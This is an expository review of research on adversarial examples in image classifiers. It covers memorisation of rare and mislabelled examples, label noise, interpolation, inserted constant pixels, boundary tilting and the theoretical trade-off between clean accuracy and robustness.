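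Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. A few subpopulations are common, and a long tail of others are rare. In a training set of n examples, many of the rare ones appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, memorising its one example improves accuracy on new data by about 1/n. If it is far rarer, memorising the example barely improves accuracy. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so the best policy is to fit both kinds of example.

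The same reasoning applies to some mislabelled examples. When an example has no close relatives in the training set, its given label is usually still the best guess, so a learner that fits such examples will occasionally fit a wrong label. When a mislabelled example has many similar neighbours, however, the learner can infer the correct label from them, so fitting the wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm.

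To quantify this, Feldman considers a training set of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 types of input. The frequency of the i-th most common type is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are each the only one of their type. With ten equally common classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

He cites differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the model, as practical evidence. One such method reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% without privacy. Private methods also add randomness, so reduced memorisation may not account for the whole gap. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites later experiments on images and text that support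 the theory, but says it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets.

A rare example with a correct label can create low-margin points just as a mislabelled one does. If a cat looks much like the dogs in the training set, the network has to create a small "cat" region inside the "dog" region to classify it correctly, and the dogs nearby become vulnerable to attack. If the 100 regions in the earlier arithmetic surrounded such rare examples, they would add 0.1 points to clean accuracy instead of subtracting 0.1, and the 30% of inputs nearby would be just as vulnerable.

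Sanyal and colleagues found signs of this in CIFAR-10. The training images that an adversarially trained network misclassified had higher memorisation scores than average. Several closely resembled test images that the same network also misclassified but an ordinary network classified correctly. As the researchers raised the ℓ2 budget used in training from 0 to 1, accuracy fell from 99.98% to 86.03% on clean training images and from 95.25% to 81.62% on clean test images. Part of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training may therefore come from rare examples that the network no longer learns, as well as from non-robust features that it no longer uses. The paired images show that errors on rare training examples can carry over to similar test images, but they don't measure how often this happens.

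### Training without the hardest examples

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect of removing hard examples from adversarial training. They ranked the training examples by how often the network misclassified them during training, and called the most frequently misclassified ones hard. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

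| Training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 images | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Adding the hardest fifth to the training data raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.6 points compared with the last row. Boundary error rose from 31.3% to 35.4%.

Lee and colleagues explain the result with a variant of Tsipras and colleagues' task. Normal examples have one robust feature and many weak, non-robust ones. Hard examples have a "memorisation feature" in place of the robust feature. In the training examples, this feature is strong enough to withstand the attack, but in new hard examples it is as weak as the non-robust features. Adversarial training on m normal and n hard examples gives the robust feature a weight proportional to m and the memorisation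 feature a weight proportional to n, and ignores the non-robust features.

They prove that as n grows, clean accuracy on new hard examples rises and robust accuracy on them falls. In a new hard example, the memorisation feature still favours the correct label on average, but weakly enough for the attacker to reverse it. On new normal examples, which lack this feature, clean and robust accuracy both fall. Overall clean accuracy can still rise if the training set contains many more normal examples than hard ones.

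The theorem is weaker support than the experiments because it assumes that hard examples have no robust feature. Also, in its formulas, n affects accuracy only because the classifier adds a fixed constant to its score. If that constant were zero, the sign of the score would depend on one feature alone, and n would not affect accuracy.

Other experiments test the assumption more directly. Ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 77.6% clean accuracy, close to the 78.5% from the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the same hard images gave only 19.9% clean and 8.7% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% and 39.6% on the easy images. Random guessing would give 10%. The hard images evidently contain patterns that predict the label, but few of those patterns survive an attack.

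Networks trained adversarially on the whole set also classified up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest training images correctly under attack, whereas networks trained without those images classified none correctly. Lee and colleagues interpret this as memorisation. However, they chose these images because networks get them wrong, which explains some of the difference.

The benefit of removing hard examples depends on the perturbation budget. Removing the hardest tenth raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 52.56% at 8/255 and from 71.96% to 72.64% at 4/255, but lowered it from 83.04% to 82.70% at 2/255. At 8/255, performance began to decline once the researchers removed more than about a fifth of the images.

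The preferred method keeps every image but softens the labels of the difficult ones, so that training no longer pushes the network towards full confidence on them. On CIFAR-10 it reached 87.13% clean and 54.03% robust accuracy. On SVHN it raised robust accuracy from 35.20% to 42.01%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The network can thus learn from hard examples while losing much less robustness than it would under standard adversarial training. These results all come from adversarially trained networks, so they do not measure how much hard examples contribute to the vulnerability of networks trained without adversarial examples.

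### How much wrong labels explain

The theorem of Sanyal and colleagues assumes that the data contain dense balls, each with a single class, which may not be true of real images. Paleka and Sanyal (2022) prove a version without this assumption in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*. For any distribution of data over a bounded region, enough training examples with randomly flipped labels guarantee that every interpolating classifier has a robust error of at least 25%. The number required can be impossibly large, about 10⁷⁸⁴ for MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.2, but in experiments label noise already does serious damage with 50,000 images.

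No proof could close this gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal describe a task in which a classifier fits 1.01ᵈ noisy examples, where d is the number of inputs, and remains almost perfectly robust as d grows. With many inputs, training points can lie so far apart that hardly any new input is within reach of a mislabelled one. A classifier can then confine each wrong answer to a tiny region. Mislabelled examples do make real networks less robust, so the regions these networks get wrong must be larger than the data require. Robustness therefore also depends on how a network classifies inputs between training points, and on whether it has enough parameters to do so smoothly.

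Paleka and Sanyal illustrate one way this could happen. All their data lie along a line in a plane. To fit a mislabelled point, a classifier gives that point's wrong label to a T-shaped region. The narrow stem touches the line at the point, and the wide bar lies just above the line. The classifier is right almost everywhere on the line, but an attacker can push an input into the bar by moving it slightly off the line, even if the input is far from the mislabelled point. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that neural networks have a similar tendency, but have not proved it.

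Paleka and Sanyal prove that random label flips are nearly as harmful as flips chosen by an attacker, provided that the perturbation allowed to inputs is twice as large and the training set somewhat larger. Human labelling mistakes do less harm than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit human annotators' labels for CIFAR-10 images, about 9% of which were wrong. The resulting network was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, and clearly more robust than one trained with 9% random errors. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, about 40% of the human labels were wrong, and random errors again did more damage.

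Their explanation is that people tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few neighbours, so learning a wrong label for one makes few other inputs vulnerable. The mislabelled images did have higher memorisation scores than average. The small effect on robustness weakens the case for label noise as a general explanation of adversarial examples. If human errors in 9% of labels hardly affect robustness, correcting the much rarer errors in the original CIFAR-10 labels is unlikely to make an ordinary network robust.

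### Exact fitting without any noise

Interpolation can be harmful even when every label is correct. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) proves this for linear regression with more features than examples, where many weight vectors fit the training examples perfectly and standard training picks the shortest. The correct output is an exact linear function of the features, with a weight vector of length 1. The attacker may only make changes that leave the correct output the same, so the harm cannot come from attacks that change the right answer.

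The learned weights can be wrong in two ways. They can be too small or too large in the true direction, by an amount P, and they can include a component of length Q at right angles to it. The expected squared error on clean inputs is P² + Q². Under an ℓ2 attack of size ε it is

P² + (1 + ε²)Q² + ε√(8/π) · Q · √(P² + Q²)

Every term that involves ε also involves Q, because the attacker can exploit only the component unrelated to the true answer. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, reduces Q but increases P, and it no longer fits the training data exactly.

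With four times as many features as examples and ε = 0.4, their formulas give the following errors:

| Method | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fit | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 3 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Predicting zero for every input | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The exact fit has the lowest error on clean inputs, but under attack it does worse than a system that ignores its input altogether.

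To check for a similar effect in neural networks, the team trained small networks to tell ones from threes in MNIST. They first discarded every image that took any of three test networks more than 100 passes to fit, which should have removed mislabelled and very unusual digits. Networks whose training was stopped early still had higher robust accuracy than those trained to the end.

In a separate experiment, moderate label noise improved the robustness of linear classifiers trained adversarially on 1,000 examples with 8,000 features. With enough flipped labels, the classifier could no longer fit all its perturbed training examples, and its robust error was lower than that of the classifier trained on correct labels. Donhauser and colleagues don't recommend adding noise, since a well-chosen ridge penalty worked better at every noise level. Wrong labels and exact fitting usually occur together,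 but in this experiment the damage came from fitting every example exactly, and wrong labels helped by preventing it.

### Coarse labels and simple boundaries

Sanyal and colleagues attribute vulnerability to label noise and also to the representation that a network learns, meaning the internal features on which it bases its answer. A representation can separate the classes and still leave narrow margins.

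They construct a task in the plane with no mislabelled examples. The inputs fall in discs of radius about 0.346, centred on (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on for one class, and on (2, 1), (3, 2), (4, 3) and so on for the other. A straight diagonal line separates the classes perfectly, but the gap between the two rows of discs is only about 0.016 wide, so some inputs have a margin of 0.008 or less. A staircase-shaped boundary that runs halfway between neighbouring centres also has perfect clean accuracy, and it gives every input a margin of at least 0.15.

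Ordinary training tends to find the simpler boundary. Sanyal and colleagues reasoned that more detailed labels would push a network towards the more complex one, because the network would have to tell the individual discs apart. They tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes also form 20 broader groups. They trained one network on the 20 groups and another on the 100 classes, then added up the second network's scores within each group so that both sorted images into the same 20 groups. The second network had a lower error under attack at every budget they tried, although both had trained on the same images without adversarial training.

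## An image classifier given extra input pixels

In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) added thousands of extra inputs to the photographs of CIFAR-10. Each added input had the same value in every example, so it carried no information about the label. The classifier's clean accuracy nevertheless rose by five points, and most of the effect of later attacks came through the added inputs.

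The researchers spread the 32 by 32 pixels of each CIFAR-10 image over a larger grid and inserted pixels with fixed values in between. In the main experiment, the original pixels were five positions apart, giving a 160 by 160 grid with 1,024 original pixels and 24,576 inserted ones. They trained a ResNet-18 on these grids without adversarial training, then attacked it with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The attacker could change the inserted pixels too. Finally, they reset every inserted pixel in the attacked grids to its fixed value and had the network classify the grids again.

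| Network | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 90.47% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Inserted pixels | 95.63% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Inserted pixels, reset after the attack | 95.63% | 88.11% | 86.25% |

Other fill values, and patterns that alternated between several values, gave much the same results.

Bai and colleagues explain that the network is vulnerable because the inserted pixels never change during training, so no training example penalises it for reacting strongly when they do. In a linear classifier, an input fixed at c, with weight v, adds vc to every score, just as the constant b does. The training data determine only the sum b + vc, so v can be anything. The three-weight classifier from the margin example had absolute weights summing to 4 and a margin of 0.2. Adding a constant input with a weight of 4, and adjusting b to keep every score the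 same, halves that margin to 0.1, though tests on unaltered inputs could not detect the change.

Bai and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the classifier cannot gain the higher clean accuracy without the steep slopes along the inserted pixels. They describe training as deepening a valley in the loss around each image, with walls that are steepest along those pixels.

### Testing the claim

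Robust accuracy under PGD fell only from 0.07% to 0.00%, or about seven test images in 10,000, because the original network already misclassified almost every image under attack at this budget. A smaller budget would show whether the inserted pixels made the network more fragile. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) compared networks at 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fortieth of 8/255.

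The recovery after the reset is large, but the attack did not account for the reset. PGD also changes the original pixels, but those changes are optimized for a network whose inserted pixels have been altered too, and they do much less damage once the inserted pixels are restored. An adaptive attacker would leave the inserted pixels alone and look for the most harmful change to the original ones. Bai and colleagues did not run that attack, and they present the reset as a diagnosis rather than a defence.

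The 86.25% figure should not be read as robust accuracy. In the same paper, the reset restored accuracy to only 60.02% after a simpler attack that used 10 steps instead of PGD's 20. The recovery evidently depends on how an attack divides its effect between the two kinds of pixel.

It is also doubtful that the inserted pixels caused the gain in clean accuracy. The first layer of this ResNet-18 slides a seven-by-seven window of weights across the input with a stride of two, meaning that it moves two positions at a time. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 image, this immediately halves the resolution. If the original pixels are two positions apart on the grid, each move advances the window by only one original pixel. Some of the weights are then always applied to original pixels and the rest to inserted ones, so the layer is in effect a smaller window that moves over the original image one pixel at a time.

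That network reached 95.13% clean accuracy, so a finer first layer alone could account for most of the five points. Ordinary networks in the experiments described earlier also reached about 95% on CIFAR-10 without inserted pixels. Enlarging the images by copying pixels would have been a useful control, but Bai and colleagues did not report this comparison.

With this spacing, the reset restored nothing, and accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 0.00%. The researchers tried 24 combinations of spacing and stride. The window lines up with the grid in the same way everywhere only if the spacing divides the stride, which happens in four of them:

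| Stride | Spacing | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 95.13% | 0.00% |
| 3 | 3 | 95.10% | 0.00% |
| 4 | 2 | 93.33% | 0.00% |
| 4 | 4 | 95.39% | 0.01% |

In the other 20 combinations, accuracy after the reset ranged from 21.57% to 91.37%. A network can therefore reach clean accuracy of about 95% without its vulnerability being concentrated in the inserted pixels. The four networks also fail when the attacker's changes survive only in the original pixels, and an attacker who anticipated the reset could probably make the other 20 fail this way too.

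### Directions that training leaves unconstrained

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that inputs which never vary can make a trained network vulnerable. In a ReLU network, each neuron outputs its weighted sum of the inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The theorems concern networks with d inputs and m neurons, trained on data that leave ℓ of the d directions unused, for example because inserted pixels are always zero.

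Each training step changes a neuron's weights by a combination of the training inputs. Those inputs have no component in an unused direction, so the weights there keep their random starting values. Individually these values are small, but they add up. If k of the m neurons are active on an input, the slope of the output in the unused directions is, with high probability, at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

On the 160-by-160 grid, with half the neurons active and 96% of the directions unused, this gives a slope of 0.49. If the slope stayed constant, an output of 5 would fall to zero over a distance of about 10. Typical inputs are much longer, with a length of about √d, which is 277 for a colour grid of that size.

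Melamed and colleagues also prove that a small perturbation flips the answer, and that one direction works for every input. A steep slope at one point doesn't guarantee such a perturbation, because the slope may change further away. The theorem needs many more unused directions than neurons, so even with the 73,728 colour values of the inserted pixels, it covers networks of only about 110 neurons. It also assumes that training changes only the first layer, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't apply directly to a ResNet-18.

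Weight decay is a simple remedy in this setting. It multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each training step, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the decay. The training data produce no gradient in the unused directions, so after T steps the weights there have shrunk by a factor of (1 − ηλ)ᵀ. The output on unaltered inputs does not depend on these weights, so removing them does not reduce clean accuracy. Starting from smaller weights has a similar effect. In an experiment with MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights moved the decision boundary further away in the unused directions but made almost no difference to attacks within those 32 dimensions.

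Bai and colleagues trained with weight decay, which helps explain their four zeros. Because the main experiment used a fill value of zero, the weights that meet inserted pixels receive no gradient from the data if the spacing divides the stride. Over the roughly 39,000 updates in this training run, weight decay would shrink those weights to less than a ten-thousandth of their starting size, and an attacker would gain nothing by changing the inserted pixels.

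With a spacing of five and a stride of two, each weight multiplies an original pixel at some positions and an inserted one at others. Training keeps the weight large because it helps classify the image, but the same weight also multiplies any change in the inserted pixels, which outnumber the original ones 24 to 1. On this reading, the vulnerability comes from a convolutional layer reusing its weights across the image. Bai and colleagues instead suggest that the pattern arises because a regular alignment makes it harder for the network to learn that the inserted pixels are constant.

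### Boundary tilting

Few real inputs are exactly constant, but photographs vary little in most directions. Melamed and colleagues calculate that 216 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 account for 95% of the variance. A direction with a little variance can help a classifier fit the data, so training may give it a large weight.

Suppose two classes have centres at +1 and −1 on one coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A classifier that uses only this coordinate is right 97.7% of the time, and its margin at the class centres is 1. A second coordinate is then added, with centres at +0.1 and −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate weights for the two coordinates are (1, 10), and clean accuracy rises to 99.8% because the second coordinate corrects most of the errors that noise causes in the first.

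At the centre (1, 0.1), the score is now 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2 and the absolute weights sum to 11. The margin is 2/11, or about 0.18, for an ℓ∞ attacker, and 2/√101, or about 0.20, for an ℓ2 attacker. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.2 reduces the old classifier's accuracy to 94.5% and the new one's to 39%. The decision boundary, which used to cross the first axis at a right angle, has turned 84 degrees and now runs nearly parallel to that axis, close to both class centres.

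Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call this movement boundary tilting and show that it can have little effect on clean accuracy. In one of their calculations, the variance in the added direction is a millionth of that in the original one. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then changes the classifier's answer for only 0.2% of inputs, but it shrinks the ℓ2 margin of an input with no component in the added direction to about a sixth of its previous size.

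They distinguish tilting that corrects errors on new data, as in the worked example, from tilting that only helps fit the training set. Both occurred when they trained support vector machines to tell threes from sevens in MNIST with seven strengths of regularisation, the penalty on large weights. They measured the angle between each boundary and that of a classifier that picks the class with the nearer average image. The angle grew from about 4 degrees with the strongest penalty to 83 degrees with the weakest. Weakening the penalty increased vulnerability throughout, but it reduced test error only up to a middle strength, beyond which error rose.

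Replacing some training images with pure noise had a similar effect in a simpler task. The classifier tilted by 87 degrees when it had to fit every noise image and by 3 degrees when it could ignore them. Interpolation can therefore also narrow margins by tilting the classifier.

None of the MNIST boundaries tilted in directions with no variance, such as those of pixels that are black in every image. The penalty keeps the weights in those directions at zero because they cannot help fit the data, so inserting constant pixels should not harm this kind of classifier. Nearly constant pixels can harm it. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel to the same variance before training, test error was only 1.2%, but a few pixels near the edge of the image dominated the weights, so an attacker could change the classifier's answer without altering the digit.

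*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training reverses the tilt, after finding that adversarial examples lie closer to the natural images when the network was trained against stronger attacks.

### Dimpled manifolds

A neural network can bend its decision boundary as well as tilt it. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) start from the common view that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. They argue that training pulls the boundary close to this surface, then presses shallow dimples into the boundary so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. On this account, every image is a short step from the boundary in a direction off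 the surface.

Unlike the inserted-pixel experiment, this account explains why steep slopes might improve accuracy. With a steep slope off the surface, a shallow dimple is enough for a confident answer. A network with gentler slopes needs deeper dimples, and its boundary must bend sharply wherever examples of different classes are close together. Such a boundary is harder to learn and may miss small clusters of examples, which lowers clean accuracy. Shamir and colleagues describe adversarial training as deepening the dimples.

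Shamir and colleagues also explain the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues geometrically. The perturbation moves each image just across the first network's boundary, and the new label matches the side it lands on. A second network that fits these images therefore puts its boundary in nearly the same place and classifies ordinary photographs correctly. Shamir's group considers this explanation compatible with non-robust features, which they associate with the directions off the surface.

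In networks with two or three inputs, both phases of training were visible in plots of the boundary. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, as the account predicts.

They also compared attacks on and off the surface. They approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. Attacks confined to the surface had to move the image 3.6 to 6.2 times as far as unrestricted attacks, while attacks kept off it moved the image only 1% to 3% further than unrestricted ones.

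These figures are less striking than they look because the approximated surfaces have few dimensions. If a classifier's gradient pointed in a random direction in a space of n dimensions, an attack confined to k of those dimensions would need a perturbation about √(n/k) times as long.

| Images | Dimensions of the surface, out of all | Expected for a random direction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
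| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (two classes) | 128 of 3,072 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet (two classes) | 3,584 of 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.7 |

The measured factor exceeded the expected one only on CIFAR-10. Most directions in the space lead off the surface, so a network would be easiest to attack there even if its slopes were no steeper in those directions. The results are therefore weak evidence that training makes the slopes off the surface especially steep.

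### The number of inputs

More pixels do not necessarily make an image classifier more vulnerable, although one might expect them to if most directions are useless to the classifier and useful to the attacker. An early argument that they do is based on a linear classifier with n weights of average size m. An ℓ∞ attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can change the score by εmn, which grows with n. Tanay and Griffin reply that the score also grows with n. They enlarged the threes and sevens of MNIST from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which gave the classifier 51 times as many inputs. Its error stayed at 2.7%, and fooling it on 99% of the digits took nearly the same typical change per pixel.

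Simon-Gabriel and colleagues got a different result with neural networks. They copied each pixel to enlarge CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 by 256, and trained networks with the same number of parameters on each size. Clean accuracy did not change, but the sum of the absolute gradient entries grew with the square root of the number of inputs, and vulnerability grew with it. They had proved that this happens in networks with random starting weights, because each of n weights has a typical size of 1/√n, so their absolute values sum to about √n.

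The two results are compatible if the harm comes from weights that the data leave undetermined. Suppose 64 identical copies replace a pixel with a weight of 1. Only the sum of the 64 new weights affects the score of an unaltered image. A classifier with a penalty on large weights gives each copy a weight of 1/64, so the absolute weights still sum to 1 and the margin stays the same. Without the penalty, random starting weights differ from copy to copy, and training on identical copies does not remove these differences. Adding 0.1 to half of the 1/64 weights and subtracting 0.1 from the other half leaves every clean score unchanged, but raises the sum of the absolute weights to 6.4. An attacker who can change each copy independently then needs less than a sixth of the original perturbation budget.

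Adversarial training does penalise such differences. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found in experiments that a moderate amount of it made vulnerability depend much less on image size, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Clean accuracy began to fall at about the training strength that removed the dependence. They write that adversarial training worked as if it had first shrunk the images back to their original size.

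Other researchers have proved that robustness becomes harder to achieve for any classifier as the number of input dimensions grows, but their proofs assume that the data spread evenly over all the dimensions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that photographs do the opposite, since neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution increases. Adversarially trained networks achieved a better balance of accuracy and vulnerability on photographs of 256 by 256 pixels than on shrunken copies of them, so extra pixels that carry new information can improve both accuracy and robustness.

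### How many images a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of all possible images, natural or not, that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. They argue that if this set extends in nearly every direction, any photograph will be close to it, so an attacker will need only a small change to move the photograph into the set.

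To sample the set, they start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the image to raise the network's confidence in the class, stopping when it passes 90%. They then calculate the variance of the samples along each principal direction, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and define the effective dimension as

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

This measure equals 1 if the samples vary in only one direction, and 3,072 if they vary equally in every direction possible for a CIFAR-10 image. It was about 3,060 for an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. For natural photographs of one class, it was about 10.

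Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have a lower dimension. The most robust networks had a dimension of about 250, and some of their samples from the lowest-dimensional classes were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. Samples from the ordinary network looked like noise. Salvatore and colleagues found a similar correlation on ImageNet. They conclude that networks cannot become fully robust until these sets have about as few dimensions as natural images.

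The correlation is less informative about causes, because the dimension may partly measure fragility. The starting noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. A fragile network becomes confident after a very small change, so its samples are still almost the original noise and have almost the same dimension. Salvatore and colleagues did find that the distance from the starting noise shrank towards zero as the dimension rose. The confidence threshold could add to the effect, since the robust networks were only 60% to 70% confident on test images they classified correctly, while ordinary ones often exceeded 95%. A robust network therefore needs a more extreme image to reach 90%, so its samples have to move further from the noise.

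## The same task with a simple and a rich hypothesis space

A classifier may have to trade robustness for accuracy only because its hypothesis space is too small. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed a task where every linear classifier is vulnerable and a slightly more complex classifier is both accurate and robust.

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and n features. Each feature independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. As in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a single feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of many features predicts it well. With 22,501 features, the sum is on average 450 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of 150, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker who may change every feature by up to 0.5 can shift that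 sum by 11,250.

The more complex classifier rounds each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding them up. A feature that starts at +1 is still at least 0.5 after the attack, so it rounds back to +1. Because rounding undoes every permitted change, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. The table compares the two classifiers for different numbers of features.

| Features added up | Clean accuracy, either classifier | Robust accuracy without rounding | Robust accuracy with rounding |
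|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 9 | 52.5% | 10.0% | 52.5% |
| 101 | 58.0% | 0.0% | 58.0% |
| 1,001 | 73.7% | 0.0% | 73.7% |
| 22,501 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Unequal weights do not rescue the linear classifier. Nakkiran's proof implies that any choice of weights leaves a robust error of at least about 11%. For classifiers that simply add up some of the features, he also proves that

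robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

where γ is a positive constant that does not depend on the number of features. As clean error approaches zero, robust error must approach 100%. Random noise is far less harmful than an attack here too. If every feature moves by a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5, the plain sum of 22,501 features is still right 99.8% of the time.

Rounding works in this task because every clean value is a full unit away from the threshold at zero. It is a weak defence for photographs, where many pixel values lie close to a rounding threshold. The two classifiers give the same answer on every unaltered input, so they score the same on clean test data, and ordinary training has no basis for selecting the one that rounds.

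Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues had already proved a general result of this kind in *SoK* (2016). They describe an attack as a change in the distribution of test inputs, and call it effective against a hypothesis space if even the best function in that space does worse on the changed distribution. Moving to a richer space reduces the loss if the attacker keeps using the attack that was effective against the poorer one. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker finds an attack that is effective against the richer space. In Nakkiran's task, such an attack would need a budget of about 1, enough to push a feature to the threshold.

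Nakkiran concedes that rounding makes his first example too easy, and he gives a second in which the robust classifier must be far more complex. The input contains n random bits and a number equal to ε times the label. The label is g(bits), where g is a fixed function that no reasonably fast algorithm can approximate. A classifier that reads only the number has perfect clean accuracy, but an attacker with budget ε can erase it. A robust classifier has to compute g from the bits. If g is a random function of 100 bits, that may require a table with about 10³⁰ entries. Nakkiran doubts that such functions occur in nature, but g only needs to be too hard for current networks.

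### When the classifier can be any function

When the hypothesis space is unrestricted, the most robust classifier can be close to the most accurate one. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove this for two-class tasks in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*. The Bayes classifier, which is the most accurate possible, gives each input its more probable label, so its boundary lies where the two labels are equally probable. The optimal robust classifier has the lowest robust error at budget ε.

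They measure how far apart the two classifiers are by the Hausdorff distance. For each classifier, take the set of inputs that it assigns to the first class. The Hausdorff distance is the furthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. Within any bounded region, this distance is at most

- C√ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners
- Cε if the Bayes boundary is smooth

where C does not depend on ε. The theorem assumes that both classes have continuous densities and that, near the boundary, the difference between the densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from it. It holds for attackers limited by any norm. An earlier bound by two of the same researchers was of order ε^(1/(d+2)) for d inputs. With 100 inputs, halving that bound meant dividing the budget by 2¹⁰², whereas halving the new one means dividing it by four or, for a smooth boundary, by two.

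A task with one feature shows how the boundary moves. Suppose that two thirds of the examples are positive, and that the feature averages +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The most accurate classifier labels an example positive when the feature is above −0.347, and has 85.5% clean accuracy. Against an attacker with a budget ε below 1, the best threshold is −0.347/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.1, the threshold moves by only 0.039, which lowers clean accuracy by less than 0.02 points. At ε = 0.5, it moves by 0.347, and clean accuracy falls to 84.3%. From ε = 1 onwards, the attacker can make the two classes overlap completely, and the best robust classifier labels everything positive, with 66.7% accuracy.

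The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers any classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it in their introduction as a result about linear classifiers. The two theorems are still consistent, because C depends on the distribution of the data, as well as on the norm, the number of inputs and the region. Morris and colleagues fix the distribution and let the budget shrink, whereas Tsipras and colleagues tie the budget to the distribution by requiring ε to be at least 2η, the whole distance between the class averages on each weak feature. The corresponding budget in the one-feature example would be 2, twice the budget needed to make the input useless.

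With η = 0.03 and 10,000 weak features, a budget of 0.06 looks small but is large for that task. At a budget of 0.003, a tenth of η, the classifier that averages the weak features keeps a robust accuracy of 99.7%, and the conflict has almost vanished. (Strictly, the 2026 theorem does not apply to this task, because the strong feature takes only two values and so has no density. Adding a little continuous noise to that feature would remove the obstacle.)

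A small distance between the two boundaries does not guarantee high robust accuracy. If many inputs lie near the Bayes boundary, an attacker can push them across it and every other boundary nearby. Morris and colleagues call the quantity they bound "geometric accuracy" for this reason. They also prove a version for finite training sets, but it needs roughly ε^(−Cd) examples, where this C is a different constant, between 1.5 and 3. Even for d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ examples.

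*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) gives a condition under which clean accuracy and robustness do not conflict. If some Bayes classifier's output does not change within ε of any input that can occur, then minimising any weighted combination of clean and robust error produces a Bayes classifier. Otherwise, the classifier that minimises the combination is less accurate on clean inputs than a Bayes classifier once robust error has enough weight.

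The condition allows for noisy labels. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs fill two squares on either side of a gap two units wide, and 30% of the labels in each square are wrong at random. The best possible clean accuracy is therefore 70%, and a boundary down the middle of the gap achieves it. That boundary also keeps 70% robust accuracy up to a budget of 1. Many other boundaries through the gap have the same clean accuracy but pass closer to one of the squares.

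### How far apart image classes lie

Suggala and colleagues left open whether standard image collections satisfy the condition at the usual budgets. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives the smallest distance in each collection. Half that distance is the largest budget at which a classifier could still classify all these images correctly under attack.

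| Images | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

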